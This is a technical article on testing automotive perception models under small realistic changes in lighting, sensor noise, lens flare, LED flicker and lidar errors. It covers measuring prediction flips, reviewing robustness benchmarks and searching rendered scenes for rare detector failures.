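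Low per-pixel noise can be misleading after denoising. If a denoiser replaces each pixel with the average of a 3 × 3 block, the standard deviation falls to a third, but neighbouring errors become correlated and the sum over a large area is about as noisy as before. Testing with independent noise of the same reduced standard deviation would then understate the effect on a unit that sums over a large patch by a factor of three. Real denoisers are more selective than a block average, so the factor will differ. It is safer to add the noise to raw data and run the car's own processor on it.

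### Fixed patterns, heat and the EMVA measurements

Some pixel errors are the same in every frame. The linear-camera release of the European Machine Vision Association's standard 1288 (EMVA, 2021) distinguishes pixel-to-pixel differences in the dark signal from differences in sensitivity to light. It calls the usual name for these errors, fixed-pattern noise, misleading because they do not vary in time. This matters for flips because a constant pattern cannot make a standing pedestrian flicker while the car is parked, although the pattern does move across her image once the car drives. *DiffPhysCam* (2025), a camera simulator, combines read noise and fixed pattern in a single Gaussian term. This works for single images, but sampling the term again for every video frame would turn a constant error into flicker.

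Heat also frees electrons in the sensor, and their number grows with exposure time. Earlier releases of the standard assumed that this dark current doubles at regular temperature intervals. Many modern sensors don't follow that rule, so the latest release calls only for measured data. The best tests use dark frames taken with the actual sensor, both cold and hot.

Errors shared by a whole row of pixels are worth testing separately, because they add up along the row, while independent errors mostly cancel. In *Impact of Power Supply Noise on Image Sensor Performance in Automotive Applications*, Gilroy (2020) studied how row noise relates to electrical noise on the sensor's power supply and devised a way to measure it for low-light use. Liao, Yan and colleagues, in *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?*, show that electromagnetic interference can also distort camera images and reduce detection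 accuracy.

To measure N and r, the EMVA method takes two images of an evenly lit surface at the same exposure. Subtracting one from the other removes the fixed pattern, and half the variance of the difference is the variance of the noise that changes over time. Across many light levels, this variance rises linearly with mean brightness. For example, if the variance is 25.65 at 100 digital units above the dark level and 50.65 at 200, the slope is 0.25 units per electron, so 200 units correspond to 800 photoelectrons. The line crosses the variance axis at 0.65. Subtracting 1/12 for rounding to whole units and dividing by 0.25² gives an r² of about 9, so r is about 3 electrons. With a million pixels, one pair of images gives the variance to within about 0.14%.

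The method needs raw data, because demosaicing, denoising and sharpening violate its assumptions. EMVA publishes a separate General version for cameras with a non-linear response or no raw output.

### Exposure, shadows and colour

A shorter exposure lowers the signal-to-noise ratio as well as the brightness. Halving the exposure of a pixel with 100 photoelectrons reduces the ratio from 9.6 to 6.5. Halving the stored raw value leaves it at 9.6, which makes the test image too clean. To simulate an exposure cut to a fraction a of the original, an engineer can multiply the raw signal by a and add noise with a variance, in electrons squared, of

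a(1 − a)N + (1 − a²)r².

This adds the noise that scaling alone leaves out. Simulating a longer exposure is harder because the recorded frame has no detail in saturated areas and scaling it up also amplifies its noise.

Brightness filters on finished images can also be unrealistic, because they can brighten dark objects far more than lighter ones. In *Characterizing Perception Module Performance and Robustness in Production-Scale Autonomous Driving System*, Toschi, Sanic and colleagues tested Apollo 3.5, Baidu's open-source driving software, by adding 30, 60 or 90 grey levels to every pixel. With a typical display curve, adding 30 brightens a mid-grey road by the equivalent of two-thirds of a stop, but a dark coat at grey level 31 by more than two stops. No exposure setting brightens the two so unequally, and the result looks more like thin fog.

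The benchmark in *RAW-Adapter* (2025) applies its changes to raw data, which is the right place, but the lighting changes are large. Its low-light images keep between 5% and 40% of the light, and its overexposed images have 3.5 to 5 times as much, so none is within a full stop of the original. These settings mainly test degraded visibility. (As printed, the noise formula also adds the signal twice, so anyone who reuses it should give the noise term a mean of zero.)

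At a tunnel exit, exposure lags behind the scene because the camera sets it using earlier frames. Suppose the first frame outside is six stops too bright and each new frame halves the remaining error in stops. At 30 frames per second, the error drops below a tenth of a stop after six frames, or 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 90 km/h travels 5 metres. The first frames lose information to saturation, while the last ones go through a series of small exposure changes that could cause flips even though the pedestrian is clearly visible. Testing this requires the whole sequence because brightening a single still doesn't affect a tracker's history.

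Simulating shadows realistically requires a model of the light sources. An object that casts a shadow blocks direct sun but not all the light from the sky, so the shaded side of a person is both darker and bluer. Darkening the image with a grey mask doesn't reproduce this colour shift. To simulate mixed lighting, Liu's group renders each scene four times, once each for the sky, headlamps, streetlights and all other lamps. Light adds linearly, so a weighted sum of the four renderings can reproduce any combination of brightness levels. An engineer can dim the sky by a tenth of a stop without changing the headlamps, as happens at dusk.

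Colour temperature, measured in kelvin, describes how warm or cold light looks. Automatic white balance removes part of any change in it, so the test has to apply the change to the raw data before that correction. *RAWild* (2026) simulates raw images under different light sources and exposures, using measured colour responses from 28 cameras. Wrong white-balance settings need a separate test because *RAW-Adapter* leaves out faults in the image signal processor.

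### Flare and merged exposures

Light from low sun and headlamps scatters inside the lens. Dust, scratches and the edge of the aperture produce streaks, and reflections between glass surfaces produce ghost images. According to Liu and colleagues, a pair of coated surfaces typically reflects less than a ten-thousandth of the light to the sensor. But a headlamp can be 100,000 times as bright as the dark area around a nearby pedestrian, so a ghost at that limit would be ten times as bright as that area if it stayed as concentrated as the lamp.

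Several data sets paste flare onto finished pictures, and *RAW-Adapter* adds one of ten flare patterns to raw images. A finished picture records a headlamp and a white wall as the same saturated white, so the pasted flare is not reliably related to the lamp's real brightness. Real flare also spreads from every point of the lamp, which matters for large sources such as a nearby streetlight. Liu and colleagues calculate this spread from a lens model, but their data set omits reflections between surfaces.

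They also compared simulated frames with real ones from a phone camera at exposures from 5 to 40 ms. Cyclists in front of headlights became easier to see as the exposure grew, but at 40 ms the flare masked a large part of them. Testing only the shortest and longest exposures would miss the range in which the cyclist is clearest. They judged the match between real and simulated frames by eye, so it supports the general pattern more than any particular number.

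Many car cameras merge several captures to cover such scenes. In one design that Liu and colleagues simulated, each pixel has a large photodetector and a small one that is 100 times less sensitive. If the large one saturates at 10,000 photoelectrons, the small one has collected only 100 at that brightness. With r = 3, the signal-to-noise ratio then falls from 100 to 9.6 where the camera switches between them. A brightness change of a tenth of a stop can therefore make a patch of pale clothing about ten times noisier. A brightness filter on the merged image cannot reproduce this jump in noise. Blending the captures over a range of brightness makes the transition more gradual but does not remove it.

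### Lamps that flicker

LED traffic lights, signs and headlamps often control their brightness by switching on and off faster than people can see. If a lamp is on for 1 ms in every 10 ms, an unsynchronised camera with a 1 ms exposure catches it only when the exposure starts within 1 ms before or after the start of the pulse, a window of 2 ms out of 10. The lamp so appears in only 20% of frames, usually dimmed because the overlap is partial. The share of frames that catch some light is (T + 1) ÷ 10 for an exposure of T ms, so it is 60% at 5 ms and reaches 100% at 9 ms.

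A simulation that lights the lamp at random in 20% of frames would still get the timing wrong. At exactly 30 frames per second, this lamp goes through 3⅓ cycles between frames, so the camera samples the same three points of the cycle in turn. For 60% of starting times, one of these points falls in the window and the lamp appears lit in every third frame. For the other 40%, the lamp looks dark in every frame until its timing drifts relative to the camera's. A tracker might keep track of the traffic light through the first pattern but lose it in the second.

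*An analytic-numerical image flicker study to test novel flicker metrics* (Wittpahl, Deegan and colleagues, 2021) illustrates how sensitive the flicker pattern is to lamp frequency. At 30 frames per second, a 180 Hz lamp appears steady, while a 180.5 Hz lamp brightens and fades once every two seconds. The main restriction on lamp designers is that the frequency must exceed 90 Hz, so an exposure of about 11 ms catches at least one pulse from any permitted lamp. In daylight, however, an exposure that long can saturate the image of the road or blur moving objects.

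Wittpahl and colleagues simulated 24 combinations of lamp frequency, share of time the lamp is on, and exposure to check draft metrics for an IEEE standard. They found that one metric was flawed because its reference brightness ignored that a pulsed lamp is off for part of the exposure. According to Imatest's *IEEE 2020*, the standard came out in March 2025. IEEE SA lists flare, dynamic range, contrast, noise, flicker and colour among the properties the standard covers. These tests characterise the camera, so a good result does not show that the perception model using its images is stable.

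### Lidar

A lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Toschi and colleagues simulated its errors by adding random shifts to each point, with a standard deviation of 10 cm in all three directions, and, separately, by deleting 25% or 50% of the points at random. Both methods are convenient but crude, because timing errors move a point almost entirely along the beam, and real sensors tend to lose points on dark, wet or distant surfaces first.

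Sunlight adds photons that the detector cannot separate from the laser's. If S is the number of photoelectrons from the returning pulse and B the number from sunlight, the signal-to-noise ratio becomes S ÷ √(S + B + r²). With S = 100 and r = 3, the ratio falls from 9.6 in darkness to 3.1 when B = 900. At twice the distance, S drops to about 25, and the same sunlight reduces the ratio from 4.3 to 0.8, which is too low to detect the return. A realistic test of bright sun should therefore remove weak returns first and add a few false points.

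### Filters, simulation or real captures

| Method | Cost | Realism | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image filters | Very low; work on any labelled images | Low | Settings have no physical meaning; noise and black levels are wrong |
| Raw-image simulation | Moderate; needs raw recordings and the car's image processor | High for exposure and noise | Shadows and saturated areas of the original remain |
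| Rendered scenes | High at first, then low per image | High for light and lens after calibration | The model may react to artificial surfaces |
| Generative relighting | Moderate | Looks convincing | Can alter or erase objects; has no sensor model |
| Repeated real captures | High per scene | Highest | Covers few scenes; people and light move between captures |

Lambertenghi and colleagues collected 38 types of image change but did not test generative methods, because style transfer exaggerated colours and textures and CycleGAN, an image-translation network, needs scenes like those it trained on. Liu and colleagues find that day-to-night translation produces plausible pictures but does not represent the optics or sensor. *TaCOS* (2024) notes that Unreal Engine, a widely used game engine, lacks a realistic noise model, so the paper adds noise calibrated on a physical camera to the rendered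 images. Raw simulation is limited by a shortage of data, and *RAWild* reports that labelled raw images from a mix of sensors remain scarce.

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested how well image filters predict performance on real roads. They ran many segmentation models, which label every pixel, on filtered street images and on real images captured in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Average performance across all the filters correlated well with real performance (0.759). Correlations for single conditions ranged from 0.867 for snow to 0.349 for fog and 0.270 for the brightness filter against real night. The low correlation for night is expected because the brightness filter makes images lighter. The frost filter predicted performance in real fog better (0.680) than the fog filter did, so a high correlation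 does not prove that a filter is realistic.

These correlations concern how models rank against each other and do not show whether a filter and a real exposure change cause errors on the same pedestrian. The real images also include no small, controlled changes. Filters are good enough for a first comparison of models, but raw-image simulation is usually better for supporting a claim about small lighting or noise changes, with rendering for shadows, flare and flicker.

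Engineers can then check the simulation against repeated real captures. For example, they can put the car's camera on a tripod at dusk, place a dummy at the kerb and record 300 frames. If the detector misses the dummy in 12 of them, that count would typically vary by about three or four between recordings by chance, assuming the misses are independent. A simulation that predicts 10 misses is consistent with the recording, while one that predicts 40 models the noise or the processing incorrectly. Repeating the recording at exposures a tenth of a stop apart checks the exposure model in the same way.

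### A sample test table

The values below are starting points for a forward camera and a lidar, and should be replaced with measurements from the actual sensors and roads. The second column lists the conditions to cover, including some with degraded visibility. The third gives the small step to apply within each condition to test sensitivity. Five levels in each of the 14 rows would make about six billion combinations, so varying one or two rows at a time is more practical.

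| Source of change | Conditions to cover | Small step | Where to apply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | −2 to +2 stops from the automatic setting | 0.1 stop | Raw data, with matching noise |
| Shot noise | 10 to 10,000 photoelectrons per pixel on the object | New random draw, 100 repeats | Raw data |
| Read noise | 1 to 5 electrons | 0.5 electron | Raw data |
| Sensor temperature | −40 to 85 °C | 5 °C | Raw data, from measured dark frames |
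| Tunnel exit | First frame 1 to 6 stops too bright | 0.1 stop | Whole frame sequence |
| Shadow edge | 1 to 4 stops darker | Edge moves 5 cm | Light in the scene |
| Low sun | 0 to 15° above the horizon | 0.5° | Scene and lens |
| Flare from lamps | Lamp 1,000 to 100,000 times as bright as its surroundings | 0.1 stop | Lens model |
| Colour temperature | 2,700 to 7,500 K | 100 K | Light in the scene |
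| Merged captures | Object within 0.5 stop of a switching point | 0.05 stop | Each capture before merging |
| LED flicker | 90 to 500 Hz; on 10% to 90% of the time; exposure 1 to 11 ms | A tenth of a cycle | Light over time |
| Lidar range noise | Standard deviation 1 to 10 cm | New random draw, 100 repeats | Along each beam |
| Lidar dropped points | 0 to 50% | 1 percentage point | Weakest returns first |
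| Sunlight on lidar | 0 to 100,000 lux | 5% | Detector model |

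## Measuring sensitivity on ordinary driving data

After listing realistic changes, an engineer counts how often each one alters the perception model's output. The test has to follow every pedestrian separately, because average accuracy over a labelled data set can stay almost constant from one exposure to the next while the detector finds a different set of pedestrians each time.

### Running the test

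The engineer first fixes the detection threshold, the limit for non-maximum suppression, and the overlap a box needs to count as finding a labelled object. The threshold and the suppression limit should be the values the car uses. Retuning the threshold for every exposure would make the detector look less sensitive to lighting than it is on the road, where nobody retunes the threshold.

The next step is to run the model several times on unchanged data, because some models give different outputs for identical input. Only an effect larger than this variation can count as sensitivity. Pham, Yang and Yang (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR-based 3D Obstacles Detection*, found that the lidar detector PointRCNN differed by four to seven obstacles between runs on the same data, while another, PointPillar, gave the same result every time.

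The engineer then applies one perturbation at increasing sizes, starting from zero. For exposure, the first test might range from 0.2 stops darker to 0.2 stops brighter in steps of 0.1. If no objects flip, the engineer widens the range, and if many flip at the first step, the engineer uses smaller steps. For noise, the engineer tests many random draws at each size, because a single draw may happen to be harmless.

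At each step, the engineer records whether the detector found each labelled object, along with its class, confidence score, overlap, distance and height in pixels. The scores are worth keeping even when no detection changes, because they show how close each object came to the detection threshold.

Four measures summarise these records. Average accuracy is the share of objects found. The flip rate is the share of objects whose result changes at least once on the ladder. The smallest flipping change is the smallest perturbation that alters an object's result. For video, the missed-object duration is the longest time a visible object goes unreported.

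A flip rate means little without the number of noise draws per test. If each draw has an independent 1% chance of making the model miss a pedestrian, the model misses her at least once in 63% of tests with 100 draws, but in only 10% of tests with 10 draws.

### Sixty flips behind a steady average

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 pedestrians, and the engineer runs the five-step exposure ladder on all of them. The numbers below are hypothetical.

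| Exposure change (stops) | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found | 900 | 903 | 905 | 904 | 899 |
| Found at all five exposures | 870 | 870 | 870 | 870 | 870 |
| Found at only some exposures | 30 | 33 | 35 | 34 | 29 |

Average accuracy is 90.2% and varies by only 0.6 percentage points across exposures, but 60 pedestrians flip at least once, a flip rate of 6%. The total barely moves because as some pedestrians disappear from the output, others appear. As few as six unstable pedestrians could produce the same totals, so the top row alone understates the effect of exposure.

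At the normal exposure, the detector misses 95 pedestrians. It misses 70 of them at every exposure, perhaps because they are small, partly hidden or unlike anything in the training data, and detecting them may require better training data or a better camera. It finds the other 25 at a slightly different exposure, so the images almost certainly contain enough information to detect them, and a more stable model could do so.

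Suppose that 19 of the 60 pedestrians flip within 0.1 stop of the normal exposure and the other 41 flip only at 0.2. The share that has flipped then rises from 0 to 1.9% to 6.0%. Plotting this share against the size of the exposure change gives a dose-response curve. The curve is more useful than an average of the smallest change that flips each pedestrian, because for the 940 who never flipped, the engineer knows only that this change, if there is one, lies outside the ladder. The curve may also miss some flips, since a score can dip below the threshold and recover between two steps, so adding steps to the ladder can only raise the count.

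The engineer gets a lower figure from the same data by counting comparisons instead of pedestrians. Along the ladder, the result changes once for 41 pedestrians and twice for 19, which makes 79 changes in 4,000 comparisons between neighbouring exposures, or 2%.

Breaking the results down by class and distance can also change the conclusions. If 200 of the pedestrians stand more than 40 metres away and account for 48 of the 60 flips, the flip rate is 24% for them and 1.5% for those nearer. A slow-moving car may have plenty of time to recover from a flip at 60 metres, but a flip at 10 metres is dangerous even if rare.

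### From ImageNet-C to driving benchmarks

Modern benchmarks of this kind date from 2019, when Hendrycks and Dietterich released two altered versions of the ImageNet photographs. According to *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (2019), ImageNet-C contains 15 types of corruption at five severity levels, and ImageNet-P contains image sequences with 10 types of perturbation. Both include brightness changes and shot noise.

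The ImageNet-C score, called the corruption error, is the sum of a model's error rates over the five severity levels divided by the same sum for AlexNet, an early deep classifier (*RobustART*, 2021). The score does not show how error changes with severity. A model with error rates of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50% gets the same score as one with 30% at every level, although the first is much better under mild corruption. Hendrycks and Dietterich found negligible change between AlexNet and the later ResNet classifiers on a related measure, relative corruption robustness.

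ImageNet-P comes closer to measuring sensitivity because it counts prediction flips. Its main figure, the mean flip rate, divides a model's flip probability for each perturbation by AlexNet's and then averages the results. A mean flip rate of 0.5 therefore means roughly half as many flips as AlexNet, but it does not directly measure how often the prediction changes. *RobustART* reports the negative of the average flip probability without dividing by AlexNet's, so its figures are not comparable with mean flip rates.

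Michaelis and colleagues (2019) extended this kind of testing to object detection, including street scenes. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* summarises their result as a large loss of performance on corruptions the detectors had not seen. Dong and colleagues (2023) did the same for 3D detection with cameras and lidar. Both benchmarks follow ImageNet-C in measuring average accuracy at a few severity levels, so neither shows how many individual pedestrians a detector would miss because of a small change.

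### Recent tests of driving models

Lambertenghi and colleagues tested 32 kinds of image change on two models. They ran SegFormer, a transformer that assigns a class to every pixel, on computer-generated street scenes. They ran DAVE-2, an end-to-end network that controls steering and speed, in two driving simulators.

SegFormer's average overlap with the correct labels was 0.66 on unaltered images. Gaussian noise reduced it to 0.64 at the mildest level and 0.23 at the strongest. The brightness filter barely changed the average, which stayed between 0.65 and 0.66 at all five levels, but the model may not have labelled the same pixels correctly each time.

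DAVE-2 drove 10 roads at five levels of each perturbation, which made 50 runs per perturbation in each simulator. It completed every unperturbed run. It failed four runs in the first simulator and two in the second with the brightness filter, and five in the first and 24 in the second with the contrast filter. The results differ enough between simulators that testing in only one could be misleading.

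The study also measured how fast the car drifted sideways, relative to the lane width, to capture small steering errors that a count of completed runs would miss. In the first simulator, artificial shot noise caused no failures, but sideways drift rose from 2.83% to 9.4%.

The cross-weather study, *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, tested much larger changes. It trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from the BDD100K data set and tested them on fog, rain, snow and night images from a different data set, ACDC. The often-quoted 62.90% reduction at night is for DETR, which was already the weakest detector by day. The other four lost 50% to 58%.

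These figures come from an average that gives each of four classes equal weight. The night images contain 2,000 cars and 829 people but only 57 buses and 22 trucks, so half the score depends on 79 vehicles. For YOLO11m, the most accurate detector by day, the reduction was 22% for cars, 35% for people, 78% for buses and 91% for trucks, which gives 54% overall. Weighting the classes by their numbers in the night images instead gives about 26%. Both averages are valid, but the 35% reduction for people is the most relevant to pedestrian safety.

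The study attributes the losses to weather and darkness alone. This is doubtful, because the test images also come from a different data set with different scenes. Four of the five detectors lost less than 0.2% in fog, which may mean that the fog was thin or that the test scenes were easier in other ways. Isolating the effect of darkness would require day and night images of the same streets from the same camera.

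The closest of these studies to a real sensitivity test is the 2025 version of *On the Robustness Evaluation of 3D Obstacle Detection Against Specifications*, which uses lidar. Pham's group based most of its perturbations on the accuracy stated in sensor makers' specifications, which ranges from 2 to 10 cm. They used the smallest value, moving each point by no more than 2 cm. A shifted frame, which has 100,000 to 120,000 points, looks almost identical to the original. They ran five detectors, including the one in Baidu's Apollo 5.5, on 3,769 frames.

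Small shifts across the whole frame changed the number of detected obstacles by up to 17.5% for PointRCNN, 9.6% for PointPillar, 6.8% for Apollo, 6.4% for Voxel RCNN and 3.1% for TED, the newest of the five. The definition of this measure does not make clear whether obstacles gained and lost cancel out. If they do, the true flip rates are higher. TED had no changes at all under uniform random shifts but 3.0% under Gaussian shifts with the same 2 cm limit. The exact zero needs checking because it could mean that the uniform shifts never reached the network.

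In the smallest test, Pham and colleagues deleted one point in 10,000 from the labelled obstacles, which removed at most two points. Apollo's detections changed by 2.5% and PointRCNN's by 0.1%, while those of the other three detectors did not change. The researchers attribute Apollo's result to its filter, which combines the confidence of all the points in a region and discards the region if the total is below a threshold. Removing one point can be enough to push an obstacle below that threshold.

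The 0.1% for PointRCNN is 17 obstacles, not far above the four to seven that vary between identical runs. Apollo's results also need a baseline for run-to-run variation, since they too are medians of five runs on identical input. The share of its obstacles that moved by more than 10 cm was 12.5% when a point or two was missing and between 13% and 16% when points moved by up to 2 cm. Because the share depends so little on the kind of change, it could be mostly run-to-run variation.

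Pham and colleagues also report that when the points shift by 2 cm, the detected obstacles typically move five to eight times as far. That overstates the usual effect, because their medians include only obstacles that moved by more than 10 cm, which is already five times the original shift. Leaving out the smaller movements does not affect the largest shift, 2.3 metres.

The largest perturbation removed 60% of the points on each obstacle, roughly as many as would be lost if a white car were black. It changed detections by 9.8% for TED and 23.5% for PointRCNN. Because this perturbation removes information, the result is better evidence of how the models handle dark cars than of their sensitivity to small changes.

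DriveBench (2025) covers vision-language models, which answer questions about a driving scene in words. It compares their answers for clean images, corrupted images and no image. Removing the image is a useful check on whether an answer depends on it, but the change is too large to show how sensitive the model is to small ones. Measuring flips in these models would also require a rule for when two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

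| Test | What changed | Size of change |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 15 corruptions at five levels | Mostly large |
| ImageNet-P | 10 perturbations in sequences | Mostly small |
| Lambertenghi and colleagues | 32 image changes, up to the limit of legibility | Mostly large |
| *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* | Fog, rain, snow and night | Large |
| Pham and colleagues, shifted points | Each point moved by up to 2 cm | Small |
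| Pham and colleagues, deleted points | One or two points removed | Very small |
| Pham and colleagues, darker obstacles | 60% of each obstacle's points removed | Large |
| DriveBench | Corrupted or missing images | Large |

### Flicker from frame to frame

A driving model receives a stream of frames, so the timing of its misses matters as much as their number. Suppose a detector running at 30 frames per second misses a pedestrian in 12 of 300 frames, a miss rate of 4%. If the misses are isolated, each lasts a thirtieth of a second and a tracker can easily bridge the gaps. If all 12 come in a row, the detector fails to report the pedestrian for 0.4 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 5.6 metres.

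The engineer has to measure the length of gaps directly, because the miss rate predicts the risk of long gaps only if misses are independent. With a 4% miss rate and independent misses, the chance that three particular frames in a row all fail is 0.04³, or 0.0064%, and the chance of such a run somewhere in 300 frames is about 2%. Misses caused by shot noise are nearly independent, but those caused by an exposure shift that lasts as long as the van is in view are not.

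In ordinary driving video, people also move, turn and pass behind parked cars. A lost detection counts as flicker only if the pedestrian is still visible, so the labels need to mark when something hides her. Another option is to apply a realistic sequence of exposure and noise changes to a single frame. Any switch between detecting and missing the pedestrian must then come from those changes, although the test leaves out the effects of motion.

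### Detectors under emergency lights

Flashing lights on police cars and ambulances produce severe flicker. Between 2022 and 2025, concern centred on 16 crashes in which Teslas with Autopilot engaged hit parked emergency vehicles. *PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams et al., 2025), a study from Ben-Gurion University, Fujitsu and the University of California, Irvine, tested whether such lights could disrupt object detection.

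Researchers used the cameras of seven driver-assistance systems, including a Tesla Model 3's, to record cars with flashing lights on their roofs. They then ran four publicly available detectors on the recordings: YOLO, SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN. In the Tesla footage, the confidence scores for the car stayed above 0.9 during the 15 seconds when the lights were off, but three detectors' scores repeatedly fell below 0.4 during the 15 seconds when they were on. SSD's score was 0.98 in one frame with the lights off and 0.03 in one with them on.

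The strongest evidence that the lights caused the drops is the timing of the drops. A light sensor showed that one set of lamps flashed at a main frequency of about 1.3 Hz, and the confidence scores of all four detectors rose and fell at the same frequency. The scores did not show this fluctuation when the lamps were off.

The effect varied with the lamps. Across a set of seven blue patterns, Faster R-CNN gave the car a score above 0.9 in about 90% of frames. With a red and blue set, about 20% of its scores fell below 0.4. Scores dropped further in the dark. In a test with a phone camera five metres from the car, the lowest Faster R-CNN score was 0.95 in bright daylight and 0.59 in the dark. With a threshold of 0.5, a score of 0.59 would still count as a detection, so a drop in score does not always mean the model misses the car.

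Slower shutter speeds widened the range of scores, while higher ISO settings narrowed it. Changing the frame rate from 24 to 120 frames per second made no difference. The range measures the depth of the dips but not their duration, which also matters for planning. If a score stays below the threshold for a continuous fifth of each 1.3 Hz cycle, the gap is 0.15 seconds, or four to five frames at 30 frames per second. That is longer than the two misses that *Albireo* tolerates. The three trackers that Feldman and colleagues tested did not make up for the missing detections.

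Flare from the lamps visibly changes the colours of the car, so this is not a small perturbation. Some of the effect comes from lost information. Average scores were highest at 10 metres and lower at 3 metres, where the light saturated much of the image, and at 30 metres, where it hid the car. In other frames a person can still recognise the car but its score drops sharply, and those frames are evidence of sensitivity.

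The study did not test the detectors the car makers use, so it cannot show that flashing lights caused the Tesla crashes. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, told the researchers that it knew of driver-assistance systems that had not responded properly to emergency lights.

### Common mistakes

Coarse severity levels are probably the most common fault in these tests. If the mildest noise setting is 20 grey levels, the test can't distinguish a pedestrian the model stops detecting at 4 from one it stops detecting at 19, though only the first is at risk from ordinary sensor noise. A useful test includes several severity levels too mild for people to notice.

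Averaging can hide failures even when the steps between severity levels are small. Lambertenghi and colleagues acknowledge that combining severity levels may conceal effects at particular ones, and they published their full logs for that reason. Engineers can preserve this detail by keeping one row for each object at each step, from which anyone can recalculate the averages.

Test results can also look too good if the model saw the same perturbations in training. *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019) reports large gains on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P and discusses how much RandAugment, which randomly alters training images, might have influenced them. RandAugment changes brightness and contrast, and both benchmarks test brightness. Training on realistic perturbations is sensible, but a good score on them does not show how the model will respond to different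 ones. Engineers should keep some kinds of change out of training and report results on them separately.

Finally, many tests count neighbouring video frames as if they were independent. In the example with 1,000 pedestrians, a flip rate of 6% has a 95% margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points if they are 1,000 different people. If they are 50 people who each appear in 20 frames, the margin is wider, because someone who flips in one frame will probably flip in the next. The effective sample size is

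n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where n is the number of observations, m the number per person, and ρ the correlation between observations of the same person. With ρ = 0.5, the 1,000 observations are worth about 95, and the margin grows to almost 5 percentage points. People in the same drive also share its light and its camera, so it is safer to treat the whole drive as the unit. The engineer can resample complete drives many times and see how much the flip rate varies.

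## Searching for failures that random tests miss

A detector can pass every step of an exposure ladder and still miss a pedestrian under one combination of dim sky, bright van and warm shop light. Random testing is unlikely to find such a combination if it is rare. If failures occupy a share q of ordinary conditions, the chance that t independent random tests all miss them is (1 − q)^t. When q is 1 in 100,000, 2,000 tests have about a 2% chance of finding at least one failure.

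A failure region can be tiny even when it spans a fair part of each parameter's range. One that covers a tenth of the range of each of five parameters occupies 0.1⁵ of the space, or 1 in 100,000. A grid with ten values per parameter takes 100,000 renderings and would hit it about once. A search uses the result of each test to choose the next, so it can find the failure with far fewer renderings, provided that the detector's score for the pedestrian starts to fall before the detector misses her.

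### From scene parameters to a mapped failure

The engineer first chooses parameters that describe the scene instead of the pixels. For the street at dusk, these might be the brightness of the sky, the headlamps and the shop window, the colour temperature of the lamps, and the position of the van. The engineer then uses recorded drives to set limits for each parameter, for example the middle 95% of values seen at dusk. The engineer also has to reject combinations that no drive contains, because two values that are ordinary separately can make an impossible scene together.

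The search then needs a loss, a number that falls as the model gets closer to failing. The highest logit among the boxes on the pedestrian works better than "detected or missed", which stays the same on almost every attempt and so gives the search no direction. The logit also separates high-confidence detections more clearly than the confidence score does, since scores of 0.990 and 0.995 correspond to logits of 4.6 and 5.3.

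In each round, the search proposes a batch of settings, renders them, runs the detector and moves towards the settings with the lowest logits. When it finds a miss, the engineer repeats the test with fresh noise, checks that people can still see the pedestrian, and recreates the scene with a real camera if possible. Many studies examine the gap between simulated and real tests. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) reviews 105 studies on perception, 56 of them on cameras. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) recreated 53 rendered cabin scenes in a real vehicle and found high agreement between the two, although a model could overlook a black seat belt in the rendered version because its colour blended in.

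To find the range of settings that cause the failure, the engineer moves each parameter up and down from the failing setting until the detector finds the pedestrian again, then samples the space between those limits. A failure that persists when exposure changes by half a stop is a much bigger concern than one that disappears after a hundredth of a stop.

### CMA-Search and the dataset-bias dispute

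CMA-Search, first posted in 2021, applies this procedure to pictures of single objects. Its developers rendered 3D models from 11 categories, 40 per category, each under 1,000 combinations of camera and light, which gave about 0.5 million training images. Ten numbers describe the camera (position, aim, tilt and field of view) and 11 describe each of one to four lights (position, aim, size and colour). They sampled these values uniformly from fixed ranges, gave every object the same plain material and kept the background constant. As a result, no viewpoint or lighting was over-represented in training, and the networks could not use texture or background to identify objects.

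The search starts from a correctly classified image and draws new camera or light settings from a bell-shaped distribution around the original ones. It ranks the rendered images by the probability that the network assigns to the correct class, then uses the settings that gave the lowest probabilities to shift and reshape the distribution for the next round. This method, an evolution strategy called CMA-ES, needs no gradients. The search stops at the first misclassification or after 15 rounds, and accepts only settings within the ranges used for training.

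The table shows the share of starting images for which the search found an error and the average size of the change as a percentage of the parameters' range.

| Network | Errors, camera search | Camera change | Errors, lighting search | Lighting change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 71% | 1.83% | 42% | 6.52% |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 58% | 1.79% | 36% | 5.36% |
| Anti-aliased network | 45% | 2.32% | 40% | 7.03% |
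| Shift-invariant network | 53% | 2.22% | 25% | 6.72% |
| ViT | 85% | 1.34% | 65% | 4.63% |
| DeiT | 85% | 1.27% | 51% | 4.54% |
| DeiT, distilled | 86% | 1.22% | 55% | 4.49% |

The three transformers at the bottom of the table failed more often than the convolutional networks, and after smaller changes. Each rate comes from ten repeats with 20 starting images, so the 42% has a margin of error of roughly seven percentage points, and small differences between rows could be due to chance.

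A lighting change of 6.52% is small within the search space but not always small on a road. If the whole change were applied to one colour channel of a lamp, on a scale from 0 to 1, raising the channel from 0.50 to 0.565 would brighten it by 0.18 stops, but raising it from 0.10 to 0.165 would brighten it by 0.7 stops. The size of the change also varies widely, with a standard deviation of 5.68 percentage points for ResNet18.

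The training data evenly covered the ranges in which these failures occur. Dataset bias, where training images under-represent certain viewpoints or lighting, therefore can't be the whole explanation, although earlier work had blamed it for errors of this kind. The misclassified images also showed no clear pattern across camera and light settings, whereas people have trouble with particular views, such as upside-down objects. For driving, this suggests that balancing the hours of dusk, noon and night footage would not by itself remove the narrow failures.

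The experiment counts against biased data as the only cause, but too little data remains a plausible one. A scene with one light has 21 parameters, and just two values of each would make about two million combinations, four times the number of training images, so even evenly distributed images can cover the possibilities very sparsely. In the CMA-Search team's simpler experiments on artificial numerical data, networks became robust only with very large training sets, and the size required grew exponentially with the number of dimensions.

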